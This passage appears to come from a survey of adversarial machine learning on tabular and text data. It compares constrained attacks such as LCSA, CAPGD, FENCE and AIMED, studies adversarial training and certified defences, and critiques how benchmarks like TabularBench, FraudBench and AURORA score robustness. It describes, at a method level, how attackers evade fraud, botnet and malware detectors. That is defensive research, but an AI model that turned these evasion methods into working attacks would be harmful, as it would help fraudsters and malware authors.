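| Botnets | 95.9% | 95.9% | 95.9% | 80.1% | 60.1% |
| Intensive care | 76.5% | 54.7% | 47.6% | 62.0% | 40.2% |
| Malicious software | 95.1% | 92.5% | 91.9% | 93.5% | 88.9% |

The lead is large on phishing and botnets and small on malicious software. Individual results vary more than the averages do. LCSA cut TabTransformer's accuracy on phishing from 93.6% to 2.1%, but on the intensive-care data it cut the STG model's accuracy only to 67.6%, while CAPGD cut it to 61.9%.

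The comparison probably favours LCSA, because an attack counted only if it met the likelihood limit, which LCSA was built to meet. MoEvA2 did far worse than in the 2024 tests, leaving TabTransformer with 54.1% accuracy on phishing instead of 18.2%. The limit may not explain all of this, since CAPGD's result rose only from 10.9% to 11.3%. Zhou and colleagues left out CAA because they had already tested its two parts, CAPGD and MoEvA2, separately. But CAA succeeds on any record where either part does, so it could have come closer to LCSA than either part did alone.

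### When the learned structure is wrong

The likelihood test compares an altered record with the learned models, which may not match the real rules. Zhou and colleagues checked this on simulated tables with four columns and known equations. Where one column led to the next in a chain, LCSA's records deviated from the true equations by an average of 0.14, compared with 1.59 for CAPGD's. The classifier was 13.9% accurate against LCSA and 8.3% accurate against CAPGD. When the learned structure is good, then, LCSA produces much more consistent records but is slightly less effective at fooling the classifier.

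Zhou and colleagues then reversed arrows in the learned structure. In a simulation where one column influences two others, LCSA still kept the classifier's accuracy below 35%, but its records' deviation from the true equations rose to 9.2, compared with 2.01 for CAPGD, which uses no learned structure. They conclude that LCSA doesn't need a perfect causal model. That is true only if the aim is just to fool the classifier, because the records became much less realistic.

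A correct structure wouldn't guarantee valid records either, because the limit applies to the sum over all columns. In a table with 60 numeric columns, a typical record scores about half a point per column, or 30 in all, so a limit at the median lets the score rise by about 30. One column could account for that whole rise by moving √60, or nearly eight, times its usual error away from the predicted value. If the usual error for total debt is €500, the test could accept a total that is wrong by almost €4,000.

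Tests against explicit rules show a similar gap. On the botnet data, 99.1% of LCSA's records passed the likelihood test, but 51.5% of its outputs broke at least one known rule before repair. On the loan data, 97.2% passed and 22.6% broke a rule. The other attacks broke rules more often. CAPGD did so in 65.7% of its unrepaired outputs on the botnet data and 48.9% on the loan data. The autoencoder attack by He, Stevens and colleagues, which keeps each category valid on its own, did so in 75.4% of cases on the botnet data and 45.6% on the loan data.

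Zhou and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't depend on the learned structure. They trained an isolation forest, a standard detector of unusual records, on unaltered data and tested it on the successful attacks. Depending on the dataset, it flagged 10.3% to 52.9% of LCSA's records, compared with 21.3% to 73.7% of CaFA's and 49.6% to 85.6% of CAPGD's. This suggests that LCSA's records look more ordinary as a whole, though Zhou and colleagues don't report how many genuine records the detector would flag. Such a detector can also flag a genuine application for being unusual and easily miss one with a slightly wrong total.

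## Whether training on unrealistic attacks protects against realistic ones, 2018 to 2026

Attacks that respect a table's rules or keep a sentence readable usually take longer to run than attacks that ignore such limits. The extra time matters to developers who defend a model by training it on attacked inputs, since they may need hundreds of thousands of them. If fast, unrealistic attacks worked just as well for training, developers wouldn't have to run the slow attacks or write down the rules. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues tested this on text, network traffic and malicious software in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022), and found a different answer for each.

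### Training on attacked inputs

Adversarial training adds attacked inputs to the training data with their correct labels. If two invented pets got a bad loan application approved, the altered application goes into the training data with the label "refuse". The usual form looks for model weights θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{x' \in S(x)} J_\theta(x', y) \Big]$$

Here *S*(*x*) is the set of altered versions of *x* that the training attack may use. The attack searches for the version with the highest loss, and training adjusts the weights to lower that loss. Old attacks become less useful as the weights change, so the developer has to keep running new ones. Dyrmishi and colleagues put the total computation at 8 to 10 times that of ordinary training. Attacking the finished model once and retraining it with the altered examples added to the data takes less computation,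 and also works for decision trees.

HotFlip estimates the effect of every character swap from a single gradient, which made it fast enough for Ebrahimi and colleagues to generate attacks while training a text model. To save more time, they applied the top-ranked swaps to 20% of the characters all at once. This attack is weaker than the beam search they used for testing, because it ignores how one swap affects the next.

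### Early results on text

The table shows how often the beam search then fooled news classifiers that Ebrahimi and colleagues had trained in four ways.

| Training | Errors on unaltered news | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With random character swaps | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With noise added to embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With HotFlip swaps | 7.65% | 69.32% |

The embedding noise follows the gradient but produces points that match no real character. It still achieved over a third of HotFlip's reduction in attack success. Random swaps, which use only real characters, achieved less than a tenth. Realistic training inputs therefore helped little here unless they also targeted the model's weaknesses. The attacks on all four models used only character swaps, so the results don't show whether HotFlip training protects against synonym swaps.

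*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* found that training BERT on examples from either of two synonym attacks did not make it significantly harder to attack. Morris and colleagues trained the model on 9,595 film-review sentences plus either 7,382 sentences altered by TextFooler or 825 altered by TFAdjusted, a stricter version of TextFooler. The TextFooler examples slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered sentences, and the TFAdjusted examples slightly raised it.

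Wrong labels could explain the lower accuracy. If TextFooler changes "riveting" to "baffling" and the sentence keeps its "positive" label, the model learns to associate "baffling" with positive sentiment. But TextFooler also supplied nine times as many examples, so the difference may come from the number of examples rather than their wrong labels.

### Synonyms and misspellings

Dyrmishi and colleagues paired attacks as follows and gave each training method the same number of examples. Times are averages per example.

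| Task | Realistic attacks | Unrealistic attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Text | TextFooler (0.7 s), PWWS (0.57 s) | DeepWordBug (0.15 s) |
| Botnet traffic | FENCE (0.95 s) | PGD (0.12 s) |
| Malicious Windows programs | AIMED (45.3 s) | PGD (0.002 s), MoEvA2 (36 s) |

PWWS and TextFooler replace influential words with synonyms, while DeepWordBug misspells them, turning "poorly" into "pKorly", for example. For text, the defenders trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, for one pass on ordinary data and four on attacked data.

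| Data | Training attack | No attack | Under TextFooler | Under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | None | 83.7% | 5.5% | 12.2% |
| Film reviews | DeepWordBug | 83.4% | 9.3% | 19.6% |
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 80.5% | 17.7% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | None | 81.0% | 11.6% | 18.5% |
| Offensive tweets | DeepWordBug | 77.1% | 19.2% | 28.0% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 78.5% | 43.2% | 45.0% |
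| News topics | None | 89.6% | 16.1% | 32.4% |
| News topics | DeepWordBug | 89.8% | 17.3% | 39.9% |
| News topics | TextFooler | 89.9% | 26.1% | 45.7% |

Training on misspellings (DeepWordBug) helped on every dataset, but less than training on synonyms (TextFooler). The PWWS column gives the fairer comparison because neither defence used that attack in training. There, training on DeepWordBug produced 36% to 56% of the improvement that training on TextFooler did. Against TextFooler, it produced only 12% to 31%. Extending the DeepWordBug training from 5 passes to 20 did not close the gap.

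Calling TextFooler "realistic" overstates how realistic its examples are. Dyrmishi and colleagues ran a proofreading tool that removed 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples and only 7.31% of TextFooler's, but a proofreading tool can't check whether an example keeps the original meaning. Readers in the study by Morris and colleagues often thought TextFooler's examples did not.

Training on TextFooler examples also worked better for Dyrmishi and colleagues than it had for Morris and colleagues on the same kind of film-review sentences, possibly because Dyrmishi and colleagues generated new examples on every pass, while Morris and colleagues generated theirs once, in advance.

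### Botnets and malicious programs

On botnet traffic, training on the unrealistic attack was enough to protect against the realistic one. PGD (projected gradient descent) is an image attack that ignores the links between columns, and none of its records satisfied the known rules. FENCE updates linked columns together, and all its records satisfied the rules. The table gives accuracy on botnet records altered by FENCE, with ROC AUC on unaltered traffic in brackets. ROC AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random botnet record as more suspicious than a random normal one, so 50% is equivalent to guessing.

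| Botnet | Ordinary training | Trained on PGD | Trained on FENCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 0% (97.5%) | 100% (97.3%) | 100% (96.6%) |
| Rbot | 84.9% (63.5%) | 100% (63.5%) | 100% (59.6%) |
| Virut | 70.8% (80.0%) | 100% (78.8%) | 100% (71.9%) |

PGD training even did less harm to performance on ordinary traffic. But a perfect score against FENCE is weak evidence of general robustness, because FENCE was the only attack in this test and, like PGD, it follows gradients. Simonetto and colleagues found that a botnet model that completely withstood their best gradient attack had zero accuracy under evolutionary search.

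For malicious software, training on unrealistic attacks gave almost no added protection against realistic ones. AIMED uses an evolutionary search to edit the program file itself, and runs each result in an isolated system to check that it still works. Before retraining, a random forest detector caught 76.3% of the programs AIMED had altered. After retraining on 1,500 examples from PGD, it caught 76.8%. Training on MoEvA2's examples gave 75.8% with rules between columns and 75.4% without them, while training on AIMED's own examples gave 95.2%. Increasing the number of unrealistic examples to 6,000 made no difference.

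All of the MoEvA2 records met the constraints that the researchers had written, but being valid in this narrow sense didn't make them useful. Generating them also didn't take much less computation than generating AIMED's. The PGD examples had a further handicap. A random forest has no useful gradient, so the researchers had to generate them on a substitute neural network.

### Direction, distance and coverage

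To explain these differences, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared where each attack moves an input. They measured direction by cosine similarity, and distance by what they call aggressiveness:

$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x, x')}{D(x, x^{nn})}$$

This measure divides the distance from the original *x* to the attacked version *x*′ by the distance from *x* to *x*ⁿⁿ, the nearest real input that the model correctly places in the class the attacker wants. A value of 0.5 means *x*′ is half as far from *x* as *x*ⁿⁿ is.

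| Task | Similarity of direction | Aggressiveness, unrealistic | Aggressiveness, realistic | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.89 to 0.92 | 0.78 to 0.90 | 0.80 to 0.84 | Partial |
| Botnets | 0.88 to 0.97 | 0.06 to 0.13 | 0.09 to 0.54 | Full |
| Malicious programs | 0.39 | 0.01 to 0.02 | 42.26 | None |

They conclude that unrealistic examples help when they move inputs in similar directions and over similar distances as realistic ones. This conclusion fits the malware result, although a few extreme records may dominate the average of 42.26. It doesn't explain why training protected botnet models more than text models, because the directions matched about equally well in both and the distances matched better for text. On two of the three botnets, FENCE moved records about four times as far as PGD did.

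PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the same column, the bytes sent from port 443, so training on either taught the model not to rely on it. In text, DeepWordBug's examples clustered in a few areas of the model's internal space, while TextFooler's spread more widely. But the measure of spread adds up distances over all examples, so an attack with more successes gets a higher total even if its examples are no more varied.

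Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025), in *destroR*, found weak evidence that training on several types of attack helps. They trained Bangla sentiment classifiers on paraphrases, on sentences translated into English and back, or on all their attack types together. The combined training gave the lowest or joint-lowest attack success rate against each of five attacks, but the gains were small. BAE, the strongest attack, still succeeded 51.7% of the time, compared with 56.2% after training on paraphrases alone. They ran each test once and did not report results for undefended models.

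### Cheap stand-in or wasted capacity

The argument for training on unrealistic attacks is that if a model gives the right answer for every input within some distance of the original, it also does so for the realistic inputs among them. On this view, rules about what is realistic only shrink the set of possible attacks, so a defender can ignore those rules.

This argument applies to the botnet test. PGD and FENCE could move a record the same maximum distance, so PGD could produce any record that FENCE could. The argument doesn't apply to the other two tasks, because their unrealistic attacks didn't include the realistic ones as a special case. AIMED's altered programs lay far outside the region that the unrealistic attacks explored, and no misspelling of "poorly" produces the synonym "faintly".

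The 2022 results offer little support for the opposing argument that a model has limited capacity, so learning to handle impossible inputs leaves less for real ones. Training on unrealistic attacks barely changed performance on unaltered inputs in most tests, and in the botnet tests it did less harm than training on realistic attacks. Its failures seem to come more from missing the inputs that realistic attacks produce than from wasting capacity on others.

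Dyrmishi and colleagues advise developers that if unrealistic examples don't help at a small scale, "they will never do". They tested only three tasks and increased the number of examples at most fourfold, which is weak evidence for "never", but a small trial still seems a sensible first step.

### Attacking the payment instead of the columns

Research on card fraud provides better evidence that capacity matters. A fraudster can't directly edit a column such as "payments by this card in the last 24 hours". Raising that count from 5 to 12 would take seven more payments at the right times, which would alter other columns too. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) therefore attacks the original payment and carries each change through to the roughly 250 columns that the bank calculates.

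Some updates are simple arithmetic. If a card has spent 1,200 in the past hour, including the current payment of 100, cutting that payment to 50 lowers the total to 1,150. Switching to a new card resets the payment count to 1. Changing the time of a payment is harder to account for, because different payments then fall within the 24-hour window. For these columns, the system uses averages for busy merchants and trained models for groups with few payments.

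Each change uses points from the attacker's budget, with the number based on interviews with fraud experts. Hiding the network address takes 3 points, faking the location 4, changing the time up to 18 and changing the amount up to 26. Using another card takes 33 if its other details stay the same and 49 if they change. The attack used in training is a greedy search that uses the model's fraud scores instead of a gradient, and it beat random search at nearly every budget.

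Melo and colleagues trained boosted decision trees on data in which 5% of the fraudulent payments had been attacked. They judged performance by how well the model ranked fraud above honest payments while wrongly flagging at most 1% of the honest ones. The training prevented performance losses of about 30% under moderate attacks. Without it, the strongest attacks left the model no better than guessing. The training also lowered performance on unaltered payments by 4% to 7%, most of all when it used the most aggressive attacks.

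A model trained with a budget of 30 points, too little to change cards, also resisted small attacks better than models trained with larger budgets. This supports the capacity argument, since training against attacks that few fraudsters would pay for weakened the defence against cheaper ones. But the study didn't include a model trained by editing the calculated columns directly, so it doesn't show how much the propagation contributed.

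### Changing the examples a model reads

TabPFNv2 and TabICL are foundation models for tables, which learn from large numbers of synthetic tables before anyone uses them. To classify a loan application, the model reads up to 10,000 labelled applications as context and predicts the new one without changing its weights. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, use this to build a defence that changes only the context:

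1. Split the context into five parts.
2. Attack the records in one part, using the other four as context.
3. Put the attacked records into the context with their correct labels.
4. Do the same for the other parts, then repeat for up to 20 rounds, always starting each attack from the original records.

The attacker can see the model's weights and context, but can change only the record the model has to classify. The change must obey the rules and stay within a distance of 0.5, while the training attacks stayed within 0.3. The table gives accuracy under CAA, which runs the gradient attack CAPGD and then an evolutionary search. Accuracy is measured on the class an attacker would want to disguise. The last three columns show which part of the model the defender changed and which attack the training used.

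| Model | Data | No defence | Weights, CAA | Context, CAPGD | Context, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | Loans | 9.0% | 12.0% | 14.7% | 41.2% |
| TabPFNv2 | Phishing | 25.2% | 31.2% | 25.9% | 69.4% |
| TabPFNv2 | Intensive care | 30.8% | 31.1% | 42.5% | 51.5% |
| TabICL | Loans | 10.2% | 20.4% | 20.8% | 39.6% |
| TabICL | Phishing | 20.2% | 22.6% | 31.0% | 75.6% |
| TabICL | Intensive care | 30.5% | 32.2% | 50.3% | 54.7% |

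Changing the context worked much better than changing the weights, though the very low learning rate used for the weight updates may have limited their effect. Accuracy on unaltered records changed little.

The phishing results also show that training on attacks that satisfy every constraint can still leave a model vulnerable to other such attacks. With a context built from CAPGD's attacks, TabPFNv2 was 94.7% accurate under CAPGD but only 25.9% accurate under CAA, almost the same as with no defence. Both attacks obey the same constraints, so the difference in accuracy comes from how they search.

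Ordinary models with adversarial training reached higher accuracy under CAA, with the best scoring 69.9% on loans, 91.8% on phishing and 66.6% on intensive care, but they were less reliable. After adversarial training, one model, TabNet, misclassified every loan record in the tested class, even without an attack.

### Bounds that cover every substitution

Adversarial training protects against the attacks that the training search happens to find. A certified defence instead tries to prove that no permitted change can flip a prediction. For word substitution, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, bound how far a model's output *F* can move when the numbers in a text's embeddings change by δ:

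$$|F(x+\delta) - F(x)| \;\le\; \sum_j M_j\,|\delta_j| \;+\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{jk}\,|\delta_j|\,|\delta_k|$$

*M*ⱼ is the output's steepest slope in the direction of number *j*, anywhere in the input space, and *T*ⱼₖ limits how quickly the slopes can change. Training adds a penalty that keeps both small. Suppose a swap changes two numbers by 0.2 and 0.1, *M* is 2 for the first and 1 for the second, and every entry of *T* is 4. The first sum is 0.5 and the second term is 0.18, for a total of 0.68. If *F* is the correct label's lead over its rival, and that lead is 1, the swap can't flip the prediction.

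The second term is unnecessary for the proof, though. *M* already limits the slope everywhere, so the output can't move by more than 0.5 in this example, and adding 0.18 only loosens the bound. The penalty on *T* may still help in training by making the model smoother.

The permitted changes replace any number of words, each with one of its eight nearest neighbours within a distance of 0.5 in GloVe embeddings, but don't insert or delete words. Bouri and colleagues report percentages that they call "certified robust accuracy". These come from running three attacks, which take synonyms from other sources, on 1,000 texts that the model originally classified correctly, so they don't prove that the model withstands every permitted change.

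Those percentages exclude texts the model misclassified before the attack, so they can fail to reflect a loss of ordinary accuracy. The table compares S-GBT with GBM, an earlier method that limits only the slopes, under an attack that searches many word combinations together. The last number in each cell is the product of the other two and estimates accuracy over all texts.

| Data | Network | GBM: clean, attacked, overall | S-GBT: clean, attacked, overall |
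|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo questions | Convolutional | 72.8%, 67.3%, 49.0% | 63.3%, 90.7%, 57.4% |
| Yahoo questions | Recurrent | 73.0%, 68.6%, 50.1% | 66.4%, 89.8%, 59.6% |
| Film reviews | Convolutional | 90.2%, 84.3%, 76.0% | 79.4%, 92.3%, 73.3% |
| Film reviews | Recurrent | 89.6%, 84.3%, 75.5% | 88.4%, 92.4%, 81.7% |

The largest reported gain, 23.4 points, shrinks to about 8, and on film reviews the convolutional network does slightly worse with S-GBT than with GBM. Even this comparison may be too favorable to S-GBT. Every rival method's accuracy under attack is below its clean accuracy, as it would be if those figures already counted the mistakes made without an attack. If they do, GBM would be ahead in all four rows.

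## Robustness scores that count only valid records, 2024 to 2026

An attack on tabular data often produces records that no real system would accept, such as a loan whose monthly instalment doesn't match its length. How researchers score these records can by itself make the same model look weak or strong.

### Three rules, one model

Suppose a lender's model correctly refuses 100 applications. An attack that ignores the table's rules alters all 100 and gets 80 of them approved. Only 10 of the altered applications are valid, and the model approves 4 of those 10. A second version of the attack repairs each application after every change, so all 100 are valid, and the model approves 55.

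| Treatment of invalid records | Correct refusals | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count as successes if the model approves them | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| Discard, and count as failed attacks | 96 of 100 | 96% |
| Discard, and leave out of the total | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Repair during the attack | 45 of 100 | 45% |

The 20% exaggerates the danger, because the lender's software would reject most of those 80 applications before they reached the model. The 96% is accurate for the first attack, but we can learn little from it about an applicant who knows the rules. The 60% covers only the ten applications that happened to stay valid, which may not be typical. The 45% is the best guide to what a careful applicant could achieve, although a better attack might lower it.

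### What 53 studies enforced

All of these rules except the first need a list of the conditions that make a record valid, and many researchers have used an incomplete list. In a 2025 review, Dyrmishi and colleagues checked 53 studies of attacks on tabular data for three kinds of constraint.

| Constraint | Example | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Some features stay fixed | Nobody can change their blood type | 33 |
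| Types and ranges are valid | Age is a whole number from 0 to 120 | 38 |
| Relations between columns hold | Total debt is the sum of its parts | 28 |
| All three | | 13 |

Only about a quarter of the studies addressed all three. The figure of 28 for relations is also a high estimate, because it includes studies that never checked the relations explicitly. Some of these relied on generative models, which learn to imitate real records and may learn the relations too. But the review cites a finding that up to 99% of the records from such models broke a rule.

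Of the 53 studies, 44 at least partly accounted for whether their records were feasible. Eleven at least partly accounted for plausibility, but two of those did so only by rounding whole-number features and keeping values within a range.

### TabularBench

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, ran a common test on more than 200 neural networks. The networks had five designs and were trained on data about loans, phishing, botnets, intensive care and malicious software. The researchers attacked each one with the Constrained Adaptive Attack, which combines a gradient attack with an evolutionary search, and counted every invalid record as a failed attack. They also tried attacks that ignored the rules for valid records. The table gives accuracy for some of the models with ordinary training, measured on the class an attacker would want to disguise.

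| Data | Model | No attack | Attack ignores rules | Attack follows rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | TabTransformer | 69.5% | 69.5% | 7.9% |
| Loans | RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.0% |
| Loans | STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 53.6% |
| Phishing | RLN | 94.4% | 90.1% | 10.8% |
| Phishing | STG | 93.3% | 59.6% | 58.0% |
| Botnets | TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% |

On the loan data, the attack that ignored the rules had no measurable effect, so all three models looked perfectly robust. On the phishing data, it would have led a tester to choose RLN over STG, although STG was more than five times as accurate against the attack that followed the rules. Accuracy without an attack was no better a guide to robustness, since the three loan models scored within about three points of each other.

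Adversarial training raised TabTransformer's accuracy on attacked loans from 7.9% to 70.3%, and RLN's from zero to 63.0%. The results include exceptions to Simonetto and colleagues' statement that it helped "for all the cases". For example, STG's accuracy on attacked loans fell from 53.6% to 12.1%, mainly because the retrained model detected only 15.6% of the bad loans even without an attack.

Scoring only one class causes another problem, because a model that flagged every web address as phishing would get a robustness score of 100%. After adversarial training, TabNet had the highest robust accuracy of the five designs on phishing, at 91.8%. But its overall accuracy without an attack was 70%, which means it wrongly flagged about 59% of the legitimate addresses. STG was almost as robust, at 90.0%, but wrongly flagged about 22% of them.

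Adding synthetic records to the training data had similar side effects. For the model VIME, records from the generator CTGAN raised robust accuracy on loans from 10.4% to 76.8% when combined with adversarial training, but lowered overall accuracy from 65.1% to 53.5%. Records from another generator, TVAE, gave a better trade-off, with 66.1% robust accuracy and 62.8% overall accuracy. Cutmix worked best most often, in 7 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. It mixes half the columns of one record with half the columns of another from the same class.

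### FraudBench

TabularBench counts invalid records as failures and also uses an attack that avoids producing them. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, measured how much each of these choices matters. They attacked the same neural network in four ways:

1. Run a gradient attack without enforcing any rules, and score every record.
2. Run the same attack, but score only the valid records.
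3. Repair each record after every step of the attack. For loans, this means recalculating the instalment from the amount, interest rate and length. For payments, it means keeping exactly one category per column.
4. Repair each record in the same way, and also forbid changes to columns that the attacker doesn't control, such as a credit bureau's records.

The table gives the number of valid records that changed the model's prediction, averaged over three runs. Filtering can't add valid records, so the first two methods share a column.

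| Data | No rules during attack | Repair at each step | Repair and fixed columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Online card payments | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Simulated card payments | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

On a test set of about 26,800 loans, an attack that ignored the rules produced almost no valid successes, while one that followed them produced thousands within the same limit on the size of changes.

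Forbidding some changes to the loans made the attack more successful when only valid records counted, probably because the repair covered only some of the rules. Without fixed columns, the attack changed about 2,830 predictions, but 27% of those records were invalid. With fixed columns, it changed almost the same number, and every record was valid. Fixing the columns stopped the attack from breaking other rules but apparently didn't make the model easier to fool.

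With online payments, holding columns fixed had the opposite effect, because the attacker could no longer change many of the columns that the model relied on. Zeng and colleagues conclude that testers should consider separately whether a record is valid and whether the attacker could produce it. However, their counts include every changed prediction, so a change that makes the model flag a legitimate payment counts as much as one that makes it miss a fraud.

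They also used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well the models ranked bad records above good ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of bad records. The network scored 0.308 on unaltered loans, 0.105 under the attack that ignored the rules, and 0.306 after filtering, so a reader who saw only the filtered score would think the attack had failed.

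Zeng and colleagues say that they removed invalid records and scored the rest, but their filtered scores don't quite match this description. For online payments, the attack produced no valid records, so there would have been nothing left to score, yet they report 0.433, exactly the score on unaltered payments. They seem to have replaced the invalid records with the originals, which amounts to counting invalid records as failed attacks.

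That also helps explain why filtering changed which model ranked first. Under a black-box method called Square Attack, the neural network ranked first of three models on online payments, and XGBoost, a set of boosted decision trees, ranked last. After filtering, the order reversed. But the neural network's filtered score, 0.432, was almost the same as its score without an attack, so the filtered ranking probably reflects ordinary performance more than robustness. Zeng and colleagues didn't run Square Attack with repairs at each step, so their results don't show which model would best withstand an attacker who keeps records valid.

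Adversarial training improved the neural network's score on all three datasets under the fourth method. On loans, for example, the score rose from 0.105 to 0.316. Clipping unusually high or low values before prediction didn't help on loans and lowered the scores on both payment datasets.

### AURORA's discount for unrealistic records

A tester can give unrealistic records less weight instead of accepting or rejecting each record outright. Miguel Silva and colleagues introduced a tool that does this, AURORA, in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*. They tried it on 1,000 records of network traffic and one intrusion detector, built with the boosted-tree software CatBoost. The detector used two numerical features (bytes sent and longest gap between packets) and two categorical ones (protocol and connection state). It labelled 99.3% of the unaltered records correctly.

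Boosted trees have no useful gradient, so all the attacks in this test were black-box. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright designed one of them, HopSkipJump, to use only predicted labels (*HopSkipJumpAttack*, 2019). *Back in Black* (2021) describes the steps. The attack adds random noise until the label changes, then repeatedly halves the distance between the altered and original inputs to find the boundary between the two labels. It estimates a gradient there and uses it to choose the next move.

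This process can produce invalid categories. Each one-hot entry for the connection state should be 0 or 1, but HopSkipJump produced values as high as 247,739. In the constrained version, AURORA rounds the whole-number column and keeps only the highest entry in each category after the attack finishes.

A2PM, the only method in the test built for tables, comes from Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça (2022), in *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns*. Two of its three creators also worked on AURORA. It changes a number by

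$$P = (M - m)\,\varepsilon$$

where *m* and *M* are the lowest and highest values the column may take, and ε is a random fraction. It adds or subtracts *P* and keeps the result within the range. For categories, it substitutes a combination that appears in real records of the same class. It makes these changes at random and repeats them for several rounds, so it is not a greedy search.

AURORA measures each record's distance from the original and reduces the weight of results beyond a threshold:

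$$\text{threshold} = 2C + \sum_j \left|\operatorname{median}(X_j)\right|$$

*C* is the number of categorical columns, and the sum covers the scaled numeric columns. Each category swap adds 2 to the distance because it changes two one-hot entries. The table gives results for untargeted attacks, where any wrong label counts as a success.

| Attack | Version | Distance | Predictions changed | After discount |
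|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | Unconstrained | 147.22 | 81.8% | 0.12% |
| HopSkipJump | Constrained | 4.0 | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| Boundary Attack | Unconstrained | 147.22 | 68.8% | 0.1% |
| Boundary Attack | Constrained | 2.0 | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| A2PM | Built for tables | 2.05 | 89.2% | 89.2% |

A2PM was the most successful method and took 0.17 seconds, while each version of HopSkipJump took more than three minutes. A fourth method, ZOO, changed no predictions.

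AURORA combines three measures into a robustness score from 0 to 100:

$$\text{score} = 100 - \frac{\text{targeted success} + \text{predictions changed} + \text{loss of accuracy}}{3}$$

Targeted success is the share of records that the detector moves to a label the attacker chose. The worst-case score uses the most effective attack for each measure. For the same detector, this score was 73 ("robust" on AURORA's scale) with the unconstrained methods and 13 ("not robust") with the constrained methods and A2PM. Discarding invalid attacks, or giving them almost no weight, can therefore make a model look safe if nobody has tried an attack suited to its data. Silva and colleagues present the 73 as an example of how a tester could misjudge a model.

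Even the 73 depends on AURORA discounting the first two measures but not the loss of accuracy, which was 81.07% for unconstrained HopSkipJump. Discounting all three would raise the score to almost 100. Discounting none would lower it to about 12, close to the 13 from the more suitable attacks. Counting impossible records would therefore give nearly the right score here, but only by coincidence, because the success rate of invalid attacks doesn't determine that of valid ones.

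AURORA also reports a standard score, which averages over all the attacks, including those that fail. It was 65 for the constrained methods and A2PM. Leaving out ZOO, which never worked, would lower it to about 54, so adding a useless attack makes the detector look more robust.

### How realistic the accepted records were

Silva and colleagues chose a lenient threshold. With two categorical columns, it is just over 4, which is enough to change both categories completely. Constrained HopSkipJump had a typical distance of 4.0 against a threshold of 4.05, so its results were not discounted, but a stricter limit would have reduced their weight.

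The constrained versions also have no rules linking the columns, so they could pair the UDP protocol with a connection reset, which UDP doesn't have. On the other hand, repairing a record only after the attack ends can undo a success that repairs during the attack might have preserved. The 42.9% could therefore overestimate or underestimate what a realistic version of HopSkipJump could do.

A2PM handles linked categories better than the saliency map attack, which was first designed for images of digits. In 2022 tests by Vitorino and colleagues, the saliency map attack assigned one network connection to both port 80 and port 88, and another to two protocols. A2PM changed a connection's state and history together, replacing them with a pair of values that real attacks had used.

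A2PM changes numeric columns separately, so it can make them inconsistent with each other. This happens in one altered record that Vitorino and colleagues describe as valid traffic. The original connection lasted 109 seconds at 0.0825 packets per second, or about nine packets. Its average gap between packets was 13.6 seconds, which is consistent with that count. After the attack, the connection lasts 119 seconds at 0.0429 packets per second, or about five packets. The average gap should therefore be nearly 30 seconds, but the altered record gives 19.4.

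Their 2022 tests locked the port and protocol so that each altered record would still describe the same kind of intrusion and keep its correct label. The AURORA study mentions no such lock. With only four features, a new protocol and state could change a record's correct label, so the 89.2% may include some cases where the prediction should have changed.

### When the total changes too

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, left invalid records out of the total. They compared an ordinary neural network with kernel machines, which classify a record by its similarity to the training records:

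$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i \, K(x, x_i)$$

*K* measures how similar the new record *x* is to training record *xᵢ*, and αᵢ is a learned weight. One of the two kernel machines, a recursive feature machine, also learns which columns matter most for measuring similarity.

The researchers attacked the models with CaFA, which mines its rules from the data, and reported accuracy only for records that satisfied those rules. Each cell in the table shows accuracy without an attack, then accuracy under attack at the smallest and largest of three limits on the size of changes. The accuracies under attack were measured after CaFA's final repair step.

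| Data | Neural network | Plain kernel machine | Recursive feature machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 94.8%, 42.0%, 31.5% | 92.6%, 31.1%, 32.2% | 95.2%, 63.5%, 41.8% |
| Bank marketing | 87.8%, 84.3%, 64.6% | 89.7%, 85.7%, 85.9% | 89.7%, 75.0%, 70.8% |
| Census (Adult) | 84.3%, 64.2%, 60.0% | 72.4%, 51.2%, 40.0% | 80.8%, 38.0%, 30.4% |

The recursive feature machine did best on the phishing data, the plain kernel machine on the marketing data, and the neural network on the census data. Yadav and colleagues conclude that kernel machines are more robust than the neural network on phishing and marketing, and less robust on census. But under the smallest limit, the neural network beat the plain kernel machine on phishing and the recursive feature machine on marketing.

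Even these comparisons are uncertain because the scores count only valid records. Before the final repair, the plain kernel machine classified 91.9% of the marketing records correctly under the largest limit, compared with 89.7% without an attack. The score probably rose because the attack left a different set of records valid, and those were easier to classify. Yadav and colleagues don't report how many records remained for each model, so part of the difference between the models may come from which records each was scored on.
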